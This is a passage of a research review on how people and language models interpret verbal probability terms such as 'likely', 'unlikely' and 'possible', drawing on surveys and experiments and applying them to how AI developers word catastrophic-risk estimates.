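| "Likely" | 75% alone, 73% in sentences (Wintle and colleagues) | standard deviation of 13 points (Wintle and colleagues); 50% to 95% in the study by Reagan and colleagues |

The standard deviations come from the answers about words in sentences. Some participants could see the official American ranges while they answered, which probably made them agree more.

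### Why averages agree when readers don't

Averages agree across groups largely because individual differences cancel out. With a standard deviation of 21 points, the averages of two groups of 100 people would typically differ by about

21 × √(2/100) ≈ 3 points.

Two individuals would typically differ by 21 × √2, or about 30 points, which is ten times as much. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller's *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* reports almost the same medians for doctors, medical students and other medical professionals, but a doctor and a student may still misunderstand each other. Similarly, *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, identifies five terms that both laypeople and health professionals interpret reliably, but it selected terms whose numbers were consistent across studies, which doesn't show that individuals agree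 on them.

Even people who work together seem to attach different numbers to the same probability words. Beyth-Marom's 1982 study looked at staff in a professional forecasting organisation who were used to giving forecasts in words. Each person was fairly consistent, but they disagreed considerably with one another, and even more when the same expressions appeared in the organisation's own publications. According to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, the numbers for "likely" in Beyth-Marom's data ran from 30% to 80%, so at least one person would use the word for an event with less than a 50% chance of happening.

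People do roughly agree on the order of probability expressions. Vogel and colleagues describe earlier research in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but attached considerably different numbers to them. Most people would agree that "very unlikely" means a lower probability than "unlikely", but they would disagree about the number for each. For the same reason, readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" was an increase, but much less confident about what probability either term represented.

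Answers for "very unlikely" varied surprisingly widely. Their standard deviation was 21 points, compared with 13 for "very likely", and was probably about twice their average. Wintle and colleagues suggest this is because negative words make people think about an event not happening without naming that outcome, and because people get less practice at judging events that don't occur. A few participants may also have misread the question and given the chance that the event would *not* happen. If 95 people out of 100 wrote 10% and the other five wrote 90%, the average would be 14% and the standard deviation about 17 points. If something like this happened, the median would be a better guide than the average to what most readers think.

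Survey averages help a translator predict how a large audience will interpret a sentence, but they are much less useful for predicting how one regulator will interpret it or for working out what its author meant. A small team that writes "unlikely" may have in mind a probability far from the average. The members of Kent's board had worked on 29 estimates together, and their numbers still differed by up to 60 percentage points.

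### Two meanings of "possible"

Mosteller and Youtz single out "possible" because it had "distinctly different meanings for different people". Petridis and colleagues describe the answers as falling into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 50%.

Kent had noticed two meanings of "possible" decades earlier. In the first, the word covers everything that is neither certain nor impossible, and he wanted analysts to reserve it for cases where they could not estimate the odds. He therefore objected to "serious possibility", because the adjective suggests odds without stating them. In the second, "possible" means a fairly low chance, which he put at "anywhere below 40 or 30 or 20 percent".

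Readers with the first meaning in mind have no particular number to give. If a survey requires one, some may answer 50% to mean that the event could go either way. Others may give the smallest chance that still counts as possible, which is close to 0%. Ulmer and colleagues mention a linguistic theory that fits this second answer, in which a probability word is true of an event whenever the event's probability is above some threshold. If the threshold for "possible" is just above zero, the word is equally true of a 2% event and a 90% event. The surveys don't record why people chose their numbers, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

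The average is a poor translation of "possible". If 30% of readers say 5% and the other 70% say 50%, the average is 36.5%, which is almost exactly the published figure, even though no reader in this example gave a number near it.

The split could have large effects on arguments with several steps. Anthropic called each of three steps towards a catastrophe from novel weapons "plausible", which is not among the 35 words in the meta-analysis. If readers divide over "plausible" as they do over "possible", someone who takes it as 5% would put the chance of all three steps at 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, while someone who takes it as 50% would put it at 0.5³, or 1 in 8. Anthropic called the whole sequence "highly unlikely", which would probably puzzle the second reader.

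### Why "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100%

The average probabilities people give for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to less than 100%, so the two words are not exact opposites. In the survey by Lichtenstein and Newman, "quite likely" and "quite unlikely" add up to 90%. In the human benchmark that Petridis and colleagues use, the total is 85% for "likely" and "unlikely", 84% for "probable" and "improbable", and 93% for "very likely" and "very unlikely".

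The halving rule accounts for most of this pattern. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points below the top of the scale. The rule puts "unlikely" half as far from the bottom, at 15%, so the pair adds up to 85%. Adding "very" halves both distances, giving 85% and 7.5%, which add up to 92.5%. The predicted totals therefore fall short of 100% by 15 and 7.5 points, very close to the measured 15 and 7.

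The asymmetry that the rule describes may arise because people call an event "likely" when it is only moderately more probable than not, but save "unlikely" for chances well below 50%. Reagan and colleagues found that the positive word was closer to 50% than its negative in most pairs, with the exception of phrases built on "chance". If people use the words this way, neither "likely" nor "unlikely" fits a probability of 40% very well, and the gap between the two words need not be centred on 50%.

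The asymmetry does not appear in every survey. The averages that Wintle and colleagues report for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 97% for the words alone and 102% for the words in sentences. Some of those participants could consult the official American ranges, which are symmetrical, and this may have made the answers for the words in sentences more symmetrical.

Where the asymmetry does hold, a translator can't safely restate "very likely to be safe" as "very unlikely to be unsafe" before converting it to a number. On the figures above, the first phrase gives a 15% chance that the system is unsafe and the second gives 7.5%, a twofold difference that comes from a choice of wording the author may not have thought about.

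### The missing data below 1%

Anthropic usually calls a risk "low" or "very low", but surveys have rarely included such phrases. None of the 35 expressions that Vogel and colleagues analysed contains "risk", "low" or "negligible". They also excluded frequency words such as "rare", which Anthropic used to describe universal jailbreaks. More than half of the 21 samples consisted wholly or mainly of students, and none consisted of AI researchers.

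The nearest match to "very low but not negligible" is "very low probability", from the survey of science writers. Mosteller and Youtz report that averages for phrases built on "probability" ran from 6% to 91%. "Very low probability" was the bottom phrase in that group, so 6% is presumably its average. A reader who applied this figure to Anthropic's phrase would conclude that the company saw about a 1 in 17 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant anything so high. The match is also loose because "risk" can refer to expected harm as well as probability.

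The figure may depend more on the response scale than on the phrase. Most surveys ask for a percentage from 0 to 100, in whole points or in steps of five. On a scale of whole points, someone who takes "very low" to mean 0.1% has to round down to 0% or answer 1%, which is ten times too high. On a scale that starts at 5%, the lowest answer is 50 times too high. Mosteller and Youtz note that the scale affects the answers for extreme values.

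Measurements at the bottom of the scale are also imprecise. Vogel and colleagues give an average of 7.24% for "impossible", with a standard error of 3.58 points, so the true average could be anywhere from about 0% to 14%. The 1990 review put the word at 1%. Surveys this imprecise can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

This weakness carries over into tools that people build from the surveys. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used the meta-analysis to make a table for training language models to state their confidence in words. In the table, "unlikely" covers 20% to 30%, and "impossible" covers 0% to 10%. These ranges may be good enough for the trivia questions they used them for, but in a safety document they would be dangerously misleading, because a 9% chance of catastrophe would be described as "impossible".

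A finer scale would help, but a few high answers would still distort the average. If nine of ten readers take "very low" to mean 0.1% and the other takes it to mean 10%, the average is 1.09%, about 11 times the figure most of them had in mind, while the median is 0.1%. A survey designed for AI risk ratings would do better to ask for answers in the form "1 in how many?" and to report the median and the spread. It would also need to specify the harm and the time period being rated.

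## Experiments on how readers interpret probability words

The number that readers attach to a probability word depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers have kept the word the same and varied how bad the event is, how common it is, or which outcome the wording draws attention to. Others have tested whether readers follow a fixed scale when they can see it. None of the experiments below used the phrase "unlikely to cause a catastrophe", but they give some idea of how readers would interpret it.

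### How bad the event is

Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), studied how the severity of an event affects the probability people assign to a verbal phrase. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes one of their tasks, in which people estimated the probability their doctor had in mind when using the same phrases, such as "slight chance", for warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. Their estimates depended on how severe the condition seemed and how common they thought it was. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither factor explained, so a translator who adjusted for both would still miss some of the effect of context.

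Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, separated severity from frequency by comparing insomnia and deafness, which were about equally common in France. They asked 810 adults to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from each condition soon. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best-fitting probability averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. Ulmer and colleagues list a 2011 study by Harris and Corner among those that found a similar severity effect after controlling for how common the events were.

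Weber and Hilton had suggested that severe events make people think of higher probabilities because they worry. Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed that listeners suspect a doctor of being tactful. A doctor who is fairly sure that a patient will go deaf might say "possibly" to soften the news. In their experiment, 60% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, but only 17% thought so about insomnia. Participants who assumed tact put the probability of deafness at 74% on average, while those who assumed real uncertainty put it at 55%. The averages for insomnia were similar, at 71% and 57%.

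Nearly all of the severity effect therefore comes from how many people assumed tact. If only 17% had assumed it for deafness, the average for deafness would have been about

0.17 × 74% + 0.83 × 55% ≈ 58%,

almost the same as for insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was uncertain about both conditions showed practically no difference between them. One weakness is that participants answered the question about tact after giving their numbers, so some of them may have used tact to justify a high number they had already chosen.

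If this explanation is right, severity should raise the probability readers infer from "unlikely to cause a catastrophe" mainly when they think the developer is softening bad news. A company with customers and investors has reasons to do so, and a sceptical reader would probably suspect it more in a sentence about catastrophe than in one about a minor bug. This extrapolates from an experiment that tested only "possibly", in a conversation with a family doctor, which is very different from a published risk report.

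### How common the event is

*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten et al., 1986) reports two experiments in which people gave the same word a higher number when the event had a higher base rate, meaning that type of event was more common. Professional weather forecasters judged medical statements, and students judged pairs of forecasts that differed only in the event's base rate. The effect was strong for "possible" and for higher terms such as "usually", but much weaker for low terms such as "rarely".

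The students' answers looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. A simple version would be

reading = *w* × (meaning of the word) + (1 − *w*) × (base rate),

where *w* is the weight the reader puts on the word. Suppose that a reader thinks the base rate for AI catastrophes is 0.1%. If "possible" means 40% to this reader and gets a weight of 0.7, a "possible" catastrophe comes out at 28%. If "unlikely" means 22% and gets a weight of 0.95, an "unlikely" catastrophe comes out at 21%. The weights are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Wallsten and colleagues found. The worrying implication is that someone who considers catastrophes extremely rare could still read "unlikely to cause a catastrophe" as a chance of about one in five.

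The effect on low-probability terms may look weak partly because readers' estimates for them are already close to zero. A drop from 2% to 0.2% is less than two percentage points, but it is a tenfold reduction in the risk. So the experiments don't rule out large proportional shifts in how readers interpret these terms.

When a probability word describes a catastrophe, the severity of the outcome raises the number readers assign to it, while the low base rate lowers that number. In the example above, the base rate lowers the average reading of "unlikely" by about one point. If half of the audience also suspected that the developer had softened its wording and read the phrase as 40%, the average would rise to about 30%. In an audience that trusted the developer, it would stay near 21%. A translator therefore can't apply a standard correction for "catastrophe" to the survey averages, because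 even the direction of the correction depends on the audience.

Readers also disagree about the base rate. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster within ten years and someone who finds the idea absurd would interpret the same probability word from very different starting points. Translator contamination could arise in this way even when readers sincerely try to report what the author meant.

### Which outcome the wording draws attention to

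Two phrases can suggest similar probabilities but draw attention to opposite outcomes. Psychologists call this property directionality. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, give the example of a friend who might come to an event. "Some chance" and "doubtful" both suggest a low probability, but you would be more inclined to expect the friend after hearing "some chance".

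Teigen's lecture on four decades of research, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (2025), describes a simple test for the direction of a probability phrase. When people complete the sentence "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because", they give reasons for a rise, such as greater demand, but when it begins "It is not quite certain", they give reasons why prices might not rise. People agree about the direction of such phrases even when they disagree about the numbers.

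A probability phrase's direction, meaning whether it draws attention to an event happening or not happening, can affect who gets credit for a forecast. In one of Teigen's studies, one forecaster called an oil price of $20 "possible" and another called it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when a separate group learned that the price had reached $20, two-thirds of them judged the first forecaster more right.

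A phrase's direction also affects decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probabilities. A translator who replaced both phrases with the same percentage would get the probability right but lose the direction, which had strongly influenced people's choices.

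Collins and Mandel compared words with numbers in two experiments with 859 people. A financial adviser said either that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). In the second experiment, participants thought that the word was clearer about whether to invest than about the probability, and that the number was clearer about the probability. The adviser who had given a number kept more credibility when the stock rose, while the one who had said "unlikely" kept more when it fell.

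If people judge AI developers in the same way, developers have a reason to write "unlikely" instead of a number, because they would get more credit for the word if no catastrophe happens, which is the most probable outcome. However, people may judge a developer that failed to warn them of a disaster differently from an adviser who missed a profit.

The most recent experiments on positive and negative wording deal with climate science. The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for low probabilities, rather than positive ones such as "a small probability". In eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that people perceived less scientific consensus behind outcomes described in negative terms (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). Teigen adds that people tend to disregard outcomes that scientists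 call "unlikely", and recommends describing them as having a low probability.

By this reasoning, "unlikely to cause a catastrophe" makes readers think of reasons why the system is safe, while "a small chance of causing a catastrophe" makes them think of ways it could go wrong, even if both phrases are meant as 0.1%. Anthropic has used both kinds of wording. "Very low but not negligible" keeps some attention on the danger, mostly through the words "not negligible". Anthropic also described a catastrophe from novel weapons as "highly unlikely", which directs attention away from the danger.

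### Outcomes that vary in size

Most of these experiments concern events that either happen or don't, but an AI disaster could kill ten people or ten million. Teigen argues that fixed scales fail for outcomes that vary in size. In one study, participants saw how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and completed sentences about how long a battery "will" or "can" last. For "can" and "possible", they tended to choose extreme values that very few batteries reached.

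Teigen and colleagues showed people a probability distribution for the cost of a highway. Most participants (79%) called a cost between 100 and 110 million dollars "likely", although this band in the middle of the distribution had only a 16% probability. Few used the word for costs at the top or bottom end, which were also 16% probable. They seem to have used "likely" to mean "typical".

Teigen concludes that the IPCC and NATO scales are valid only for yes-or-no events. Authors can partly avoid the problem by turning a graded outcome into a yes-or-no event, such as "at least 1,000 deaths". Translators should be careful with sentences that lack such a threshold, such as "an attack could kill up to 100,000 people". The figure may be the highest the author can imagine, and "could" gives almost no information about its probability. This wording is probably common, because Teigen found that people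 explaining why something is risky mention probability less than 15% of the time and mostly say that bad things "can" happen.

### Whether readers follow a fixed scale

A fixed scale should in principle remove most of these differences. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009) with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Participants read 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability its authors intended. Some had no guidance, and others could open the IPCC's table at any time.

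The table made little difference to how people read "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as a probability below 10%. Only 7.5% of those with the table gave a range entirely within the official one, compared with 4.6% of those without it. About half of each group gave a range entirely outside the official one.

Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were confusing because they contained a second negative, such as the statement that heat waves are "very unlikely" *not* to become more frequent. A reader who missed the "not" might well have answered 90%. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives probably weren't the main cause.

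*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, later extended the research to 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results from almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One group had the IPCC's table, while another saw the official range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Printing the range raised the share of estimates that matched the scale from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". It also made answers more similar across languages, but most estimates for both terms still fell outside the printed range.

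Wintle and colleagues tested the American ICD 203 scale in four formats. They measured agreement by dividing the overlap between each participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, a reader who gives 1–15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%, shares 10 points out of a span of 19, an agreement of 53%. Average agreement was 32% in the control group, which saw no numbers, 39% with a link to the full table, 40% with a pop-up that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, and 66% with the official numbers in brackets after the word. Of the four terms tested, "unlikely" had the lowest agreement.

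The table and the pop-up did poorly partly because people didn't use them. Only 47% of those with the link clicked on it, and those who did typically used it for two of the eight sentences. Agreement was 44% among people who used the table at least once and 49% among those who used the pop-up at least once. If a developer defines its terms in an appendix, many readers will probably never see the definitions.

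The 66% figure may understate how well the brackets worked, because the measure penalises narrow ranges. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, point out that a reader who gives 45–55% for a term defined as 40–60% scores only 50%, although the whole answer is within the official range. A simpler measure, the share of best estimates within the official range, rose from 59% in the control group to 82% with brackets.

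Mandel and Irwin then tested whether forecasts need probability words. They showed 1,202 people the NATO scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%, followed by an intelligence forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger. The forecast gave the probability in words, as a numerical range, or as both. When it used only words, 40% of best estimates fell within the official range. When it included the numerical range, 69% did, and adding words to the range made no measurable difference.

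Readers who saw only words could barely tell "unlikely" from "likely", and the median answer for each was about 50%. Some of them may have answered "50%" to mean that they didn't know. About 37% of them answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 6% of readers who saw only numbers. The scenario may have encouraged this, because the forecast was that half of the civilians would survive or die, and readers who had no other number may have used that one. Even without the people who answered 50%, agreement was lower for words than for numbers.

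The table compares the three experiments by the share of estimates that fell within the official range.

| Experiment | Scale | Words, with a table available | Words and numbers together | Numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu, "very unlikely" | IPCC | 16% | 32% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues, four terms | US intelligence | 64% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin, two terms | NATO | 40% | 69% | 69% |

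The figures in different rows aren't directly comparable, because readers' estimates are more likely to fall within a wide range. "Unlikely" covers 30 percentage points on the NATO scale, while "very unlikely" covers 10 on the IPCC scale. The improvement within each row is better evidence, since the researchers assigned people to the formats at random. All three experiments support putting numbers in the sentence itself.

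Budescu also suggests changing the official ranges to match what people already think the words mean. In British and Australian samples, ranges based on American readers' answers raised agreement from 26% to around 40%. This could work well for climate reports but would be a bad idea for AI catastrophes. Readers' range for "very unlikely" is wider than the IPCC's and extends to higher probabilities, so adopting it would make the term even less informative about small risks. Budescu's suggestion that authors print a narrower range than the default whenever they have enough evidence for it is more useful here.

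Without that option, printing the scale's range can mislead readers. Mandel and Irwin warn that they may mistake a range that defines a word for the author's estimate of the event. If a developer adopted the IPCC scale and wrote that a catastrophe was "very unlikely (0–10%)", many readers would reasonably conclude that the company thought the chance might be as high as 10%, even if its staff meant 0.01%.

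### Very small probabilities

Harris and colleagues (2022) studied low probabilities in surgery, where a small chance of a serious complication can decide whether a patient agrees to an operation. They found that surgeons and laypeople interpreted the same words differently. Laypeople also couldn't find words to distinguish ten low probabilities, so even a surgeon and a patient who agreed on what every term meant might not have enough terms to tell small risks apart.

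If someone has only three phrases that listeners reliably tell apart, such as "low", "very low" and "extremely low", and uses them to describe ten different probabilities, at least four of the probabilities must share a phrase. If those four were 1 in 100, 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000, the same phrase would describe risks that differ thirtyfold. Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" have a similar problem.

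The difference between surgeons and laypeople is compatible with the close agreement that Kong and colleagues found between doctors and other medical groups. All of those groups worked or trained in medicine, and laypeople may not share their habits. Similarly, AI safety researchers might agree with one another about what "very low" means, while a legislator might misunderstand them.

The experiments give developers fairly good reason to simply print numbers for probabilities above 10%, but much less reason to do so below 1%. The lowest official range that Budescu or Wintle and their colleagues tested next to a word started at 0% or 5% and extended to at least 10%, and participants answered on percentage scales. None of these experiments tested whether people correctly understand "1 in 10,000" in a sentence about a catastrophe.

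Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment in which Knapp and colleagues (2016) told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment, using either a number such as "up to 1 in 10" or the same number with a word such as "common". People overestimated the risks in both formats, but by much more when the word was included, and their answers also varied more. "Common" probably suggests something much more frequent than one in ten. If this result holds for other words, adding a phrase to a small number could make it less clear.

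### How readers misread numbers

Numbers reduce misunderstanding but don't eliminate it. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 31% of people who read only a numerical range gave a best estimate outside it, even though the range was on the screen while they answered. Some may have replaced the analyst's judgment with their own, and others were probably not paying attention. About 19% of all participants gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest estimates.

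Context can also change how people interpret a numerical probability. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate, on scales without numbers, how certain the events seemed. The ratings depended on the description of the event as well as on the forecast. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes a related experiment on the probability of catching malaria on a trip. People who thought the destination was Calcutta later recalled a higher number than those who thought it was Honolulu. So a reader who finds AI frightening might see "0.1%" and later remember a larger number.

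Authors can also cause misunderstandings when they use numbers. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers often use round numbers as approximations, while listeners take a number such as 52% to be precise. A developer's "0.1%" might be the output of a detailed model or a rough guess that the chance is somewhere between 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000. Ulmer and colleagues also note that numbers can mislead people with weak numerical skills. Mandel and Irwin add that a single number can mean "exactly", "at least", "at most" or "roughly", and that people tend to interpret ranges in ways that fit their worldview. They cite evidence that adding a best estimate to the range reduces this problem.

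Small details of notation may also matter. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's answers were less drawn towards the middle when "unlikely" came with "0–33%" than when it came with "<33%". Readers may take "<33%" to mean "just under 33%". In a risk report, "between 0.01% and 0.1%, most likely 0.03%" would therefore probably be safer than "<0.1%".

### What online samples show about expert readers

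Most of these participants were students, volunteers or members of paid online panels, and they read single sentences about topics they had no responsibility for. The most important readers of safety documents include regulators, outside evaluators and journalists, who may read the entire report and argue about it with colleagues.

The numbers depend heavily on the type of sample. The paid panel in Collins and Mandel's second experiment put "unlikely" at 48% on average. Participants in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, who had signed up to hear about a research project, put it at 29%, although some of them could see the official scale. A policy analyst probably has more in common with the second group, so the 48% figure is not good evidence of how a regulator reads the word.

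The advantage of numbers over words is more likely to hold for experts than any particular average is. Wintle and colleagues found that people with better numerical skills agreed more closely with the official scales, but the correlation was a modest 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people. Numerical skill is therefore unlikely to make up for a lack of numbers in the text.

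The limited evidence on experts suggests that they disagree with one another too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a 2025 study from Scotland, compared professional avalanche forecasters with the people who use their warnings. The two groups' averages matched well, but individuals varied widely. Of 19 forecasters, 10 took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one of those 10 took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some forecasters may consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high because the consequences are so serious. AI safety researchers could easily call a 5% chance of catastrophe "high" for the same reason.

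Training doesn't necessarily make readers' interpretations more consistent. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular numbers with particular phrases, vary as much as other people in how they interpret those phrases when the context changes. An analyst who uses a fixed scale correctly at work may not apply it to an AI company's report.

Experts may also have stronger opinions about the subject than members of an online panel. In the IPCC experiments, people's readings of the probability words correlated with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates for intelligence forecasts, but they didn't ask about participants' views on the specific countries and conflicts. AI safety specialists nearly always have a view on how dangerous AI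 is, so even if they read a risk report more carefully than a panel member would, they may be more likely to let their own estimate influence how they interpret the author's words.

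## Tests of language models on probability words alone

People use language models to summarise and score long documents, and safety reports are long. Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, according to thezvi. Asking a model to rate the risks in it from 0 to 100 means asking the model to translate its verbal risk judgments into numbers. Models also write probability words themselves, and the August report includes a review by a Claude model.

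Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, gives an example of a model both reading and writing probability words badly. A doctor's notes call serious side effects from a vaccine "unlikely", by which she means a chance of 1% or 2%. A model turns the notes into an email that warns the patient of "a meaningful risk", and the patient considers skipping the vaccine. Neither the notes nor the email gives a number, so the doctor has little chance of noticing that the meaning has changed.

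### How models read eleven common expressions

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models from six companies, ranging from small ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They showed each model 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", one at a time and without a surrounding sentence. They asked for the probability of the event as a whole number from 0 to 100 and repeated each question ten times. Their prompt explained which end of the scale was which, because some models had reversed it in preliminary tests.

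The models' averages were close to the human averages in Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 review. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. The models also disagreed most about this word. Human answers for it cluster near 0% and near 50%, so the models' average suggests that most models answered near 50%.

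For the other words, the models' numbers were usually a little higher than people's. "Likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% in the human data and about 96% in the models' answers, so the models' numbers for these words are five to six points higher on average. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the models' combined total is only about three points higher. A five-point shift matters most for low probabilities, since going from 15% to 20% raises the expected harm by a third.

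The evidence that models have a special problem with negative words like "unlikely" is weak. The models' numbers shifted upwards for both positive and negative words, and both shifts were statistically significant. The shift for negative words was larger by only 2.1 points on average, with a p-value of about 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about one time in 20. The median difference was 0.9 points, so a few models probably account for much of the average. The paper's abstract reports a "systematic upward bias for negative expressions", but in the body Petridis and colleagues call the difference between negative and positive words "suggestive rather than established". A translator who corrected a model's numbers for negative words only would be relying on the weakest result in the study.

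In another version of the test, the researchers asked the models to give a short reason with each number. Individual models mostly became more consistent across attempts, but they differed more from one another. Asking a single model to explain its answers may therefore produce a steadier number that is no closer to what a person or another model would say.

Some of the explanations revealed strange mistakes. When asked about "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes answered close to 0, sometimes 50 and at least once 90. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a 1, and only its explanation showed that this was an estimate of how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

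### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models translate consistently between numbers and probability words. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase describing it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If the model described 43 as "somewhat unlikely" and then translated that phrase as 35, the round-trip error would be 8 points. They drew 30 numbers at random, 26 of them distinct, and repeated each round trip five times, for 150 trials per model.

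Two baselines help in interpreting the errors. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25 points. A perfectly consistent model that used only *k* different numbers, spread evenly over the scale, would still have an average error of at least 25/*k* points, or 2.5 points with ten numbers.

| Model | Average round-trip error (points) | Different numbers it came back with | Lowest error possible with that many |
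|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 20 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 12 | 2.1 |

Four models, the bottom three in the table and Qwen 14B, did worse than always answering 50. Mistral 7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, although each family had too few models to be sure that size was the reason. This matters because people scoring thousands of documents have an incentive to use the smallest and cheapest models.

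Part of the problem is that some models use different phrases for the same number. Given the same number five times, Gemma 4 8B typically produced about three different phrases, while Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always produced the same one.

A low round-trip error shows that a model uses probability words consistently, but not that it uses them as people do. A model that described 40% as "very unlikely" and then translated "very unlikely" as 40% would get a perfect score but mislead almost everyone who read its reports. The test also used the same model for both steps, so the error could be larger if one company's model writes a summary and another company's model scores it.

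### Everyday sentences, Chinese and pronouns

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), since published in *npj Complexity*, found larger differences between models and people. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2, and ERNIE 4.0 from the Chinese company Baidu. These models are now very old, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current models behave.

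The researchers put 17 phrases into everyday sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked the models for the probability that each was true. They compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. (Ballon, describing the published version, gives 13 out of 17.) GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but its median differed from theirs by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "unlikely" and "little chance". Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, puts "likely" at 80% for a model and 65% for a human reader.

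That gap is about three times the shift that Petridis and colleagues' figures imply for the same word. The newer models may simply be better, but the studies also used different human data, and only Tang and colleagues put the words in sentences. They also asked what probability the model itself would give, rather than what the speaker meant, so some of the difference could come from the models' own beliefs about launches and film festivals. GPT-3.5 generally matched the survey better than GPT-4 did, so newer models weren't always closer to people.

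Changing the language of the prompt sometimes had a large effect. The median answers in English and Chinese differed by 10 points for "highly likely" in both GPT models, and for "we doubt" by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 points in GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", which would reverse the phrase's meaning. If so, the models may have understood the Chinese sentence correctly, and the fault was in the translation. ERNIE's answers in Chinese also differed significantly from the human survey on 12 phrases, but the survey used English words, so it can't show whether Chinese readers would have disagreed with ERNIE.

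The 2024 version of the study found almost no difference between "he" and "she". In sentences with either pronoun, the models' answers varied less than those in the human survey, and for several phrases a model gave the same number every time. Ballon likewise attributes this rigidity to the presence of a gendered pronoun, regardless of which one. Kejriwal writes instead that changing "he" to "she" often made the models' estimates more rigid, which does not match the 2024 finding.

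Even that conclusion is doubtful, because the sentences differed in topic as well as pronoun. The ten gendered sentences all describe personal habits, such as waking up at 6 a.m. or taking the bus to work. The 15 neutral ones cover a much wider range of topics, including a military airfield, a charity gala and a scientific theory. Answers might vary less across ten similar sentences whatever pronoun they contained. A fairer test would use the same sentences with "they", "he" and "she".

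### Words that models write

Tang and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 chooses probability words. In one task, they gave it the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely the next one was to be below 99, with five options ranging from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 heights were below 99, so "likely" or "maybe" would be reasonable. GPT-4 did better than chance overall but was far from consistent. It scored almost perfectly on a measure of whether its choices avoided moving in the wrong direction as the event became more probable, but largely because it kept choosing the same word.

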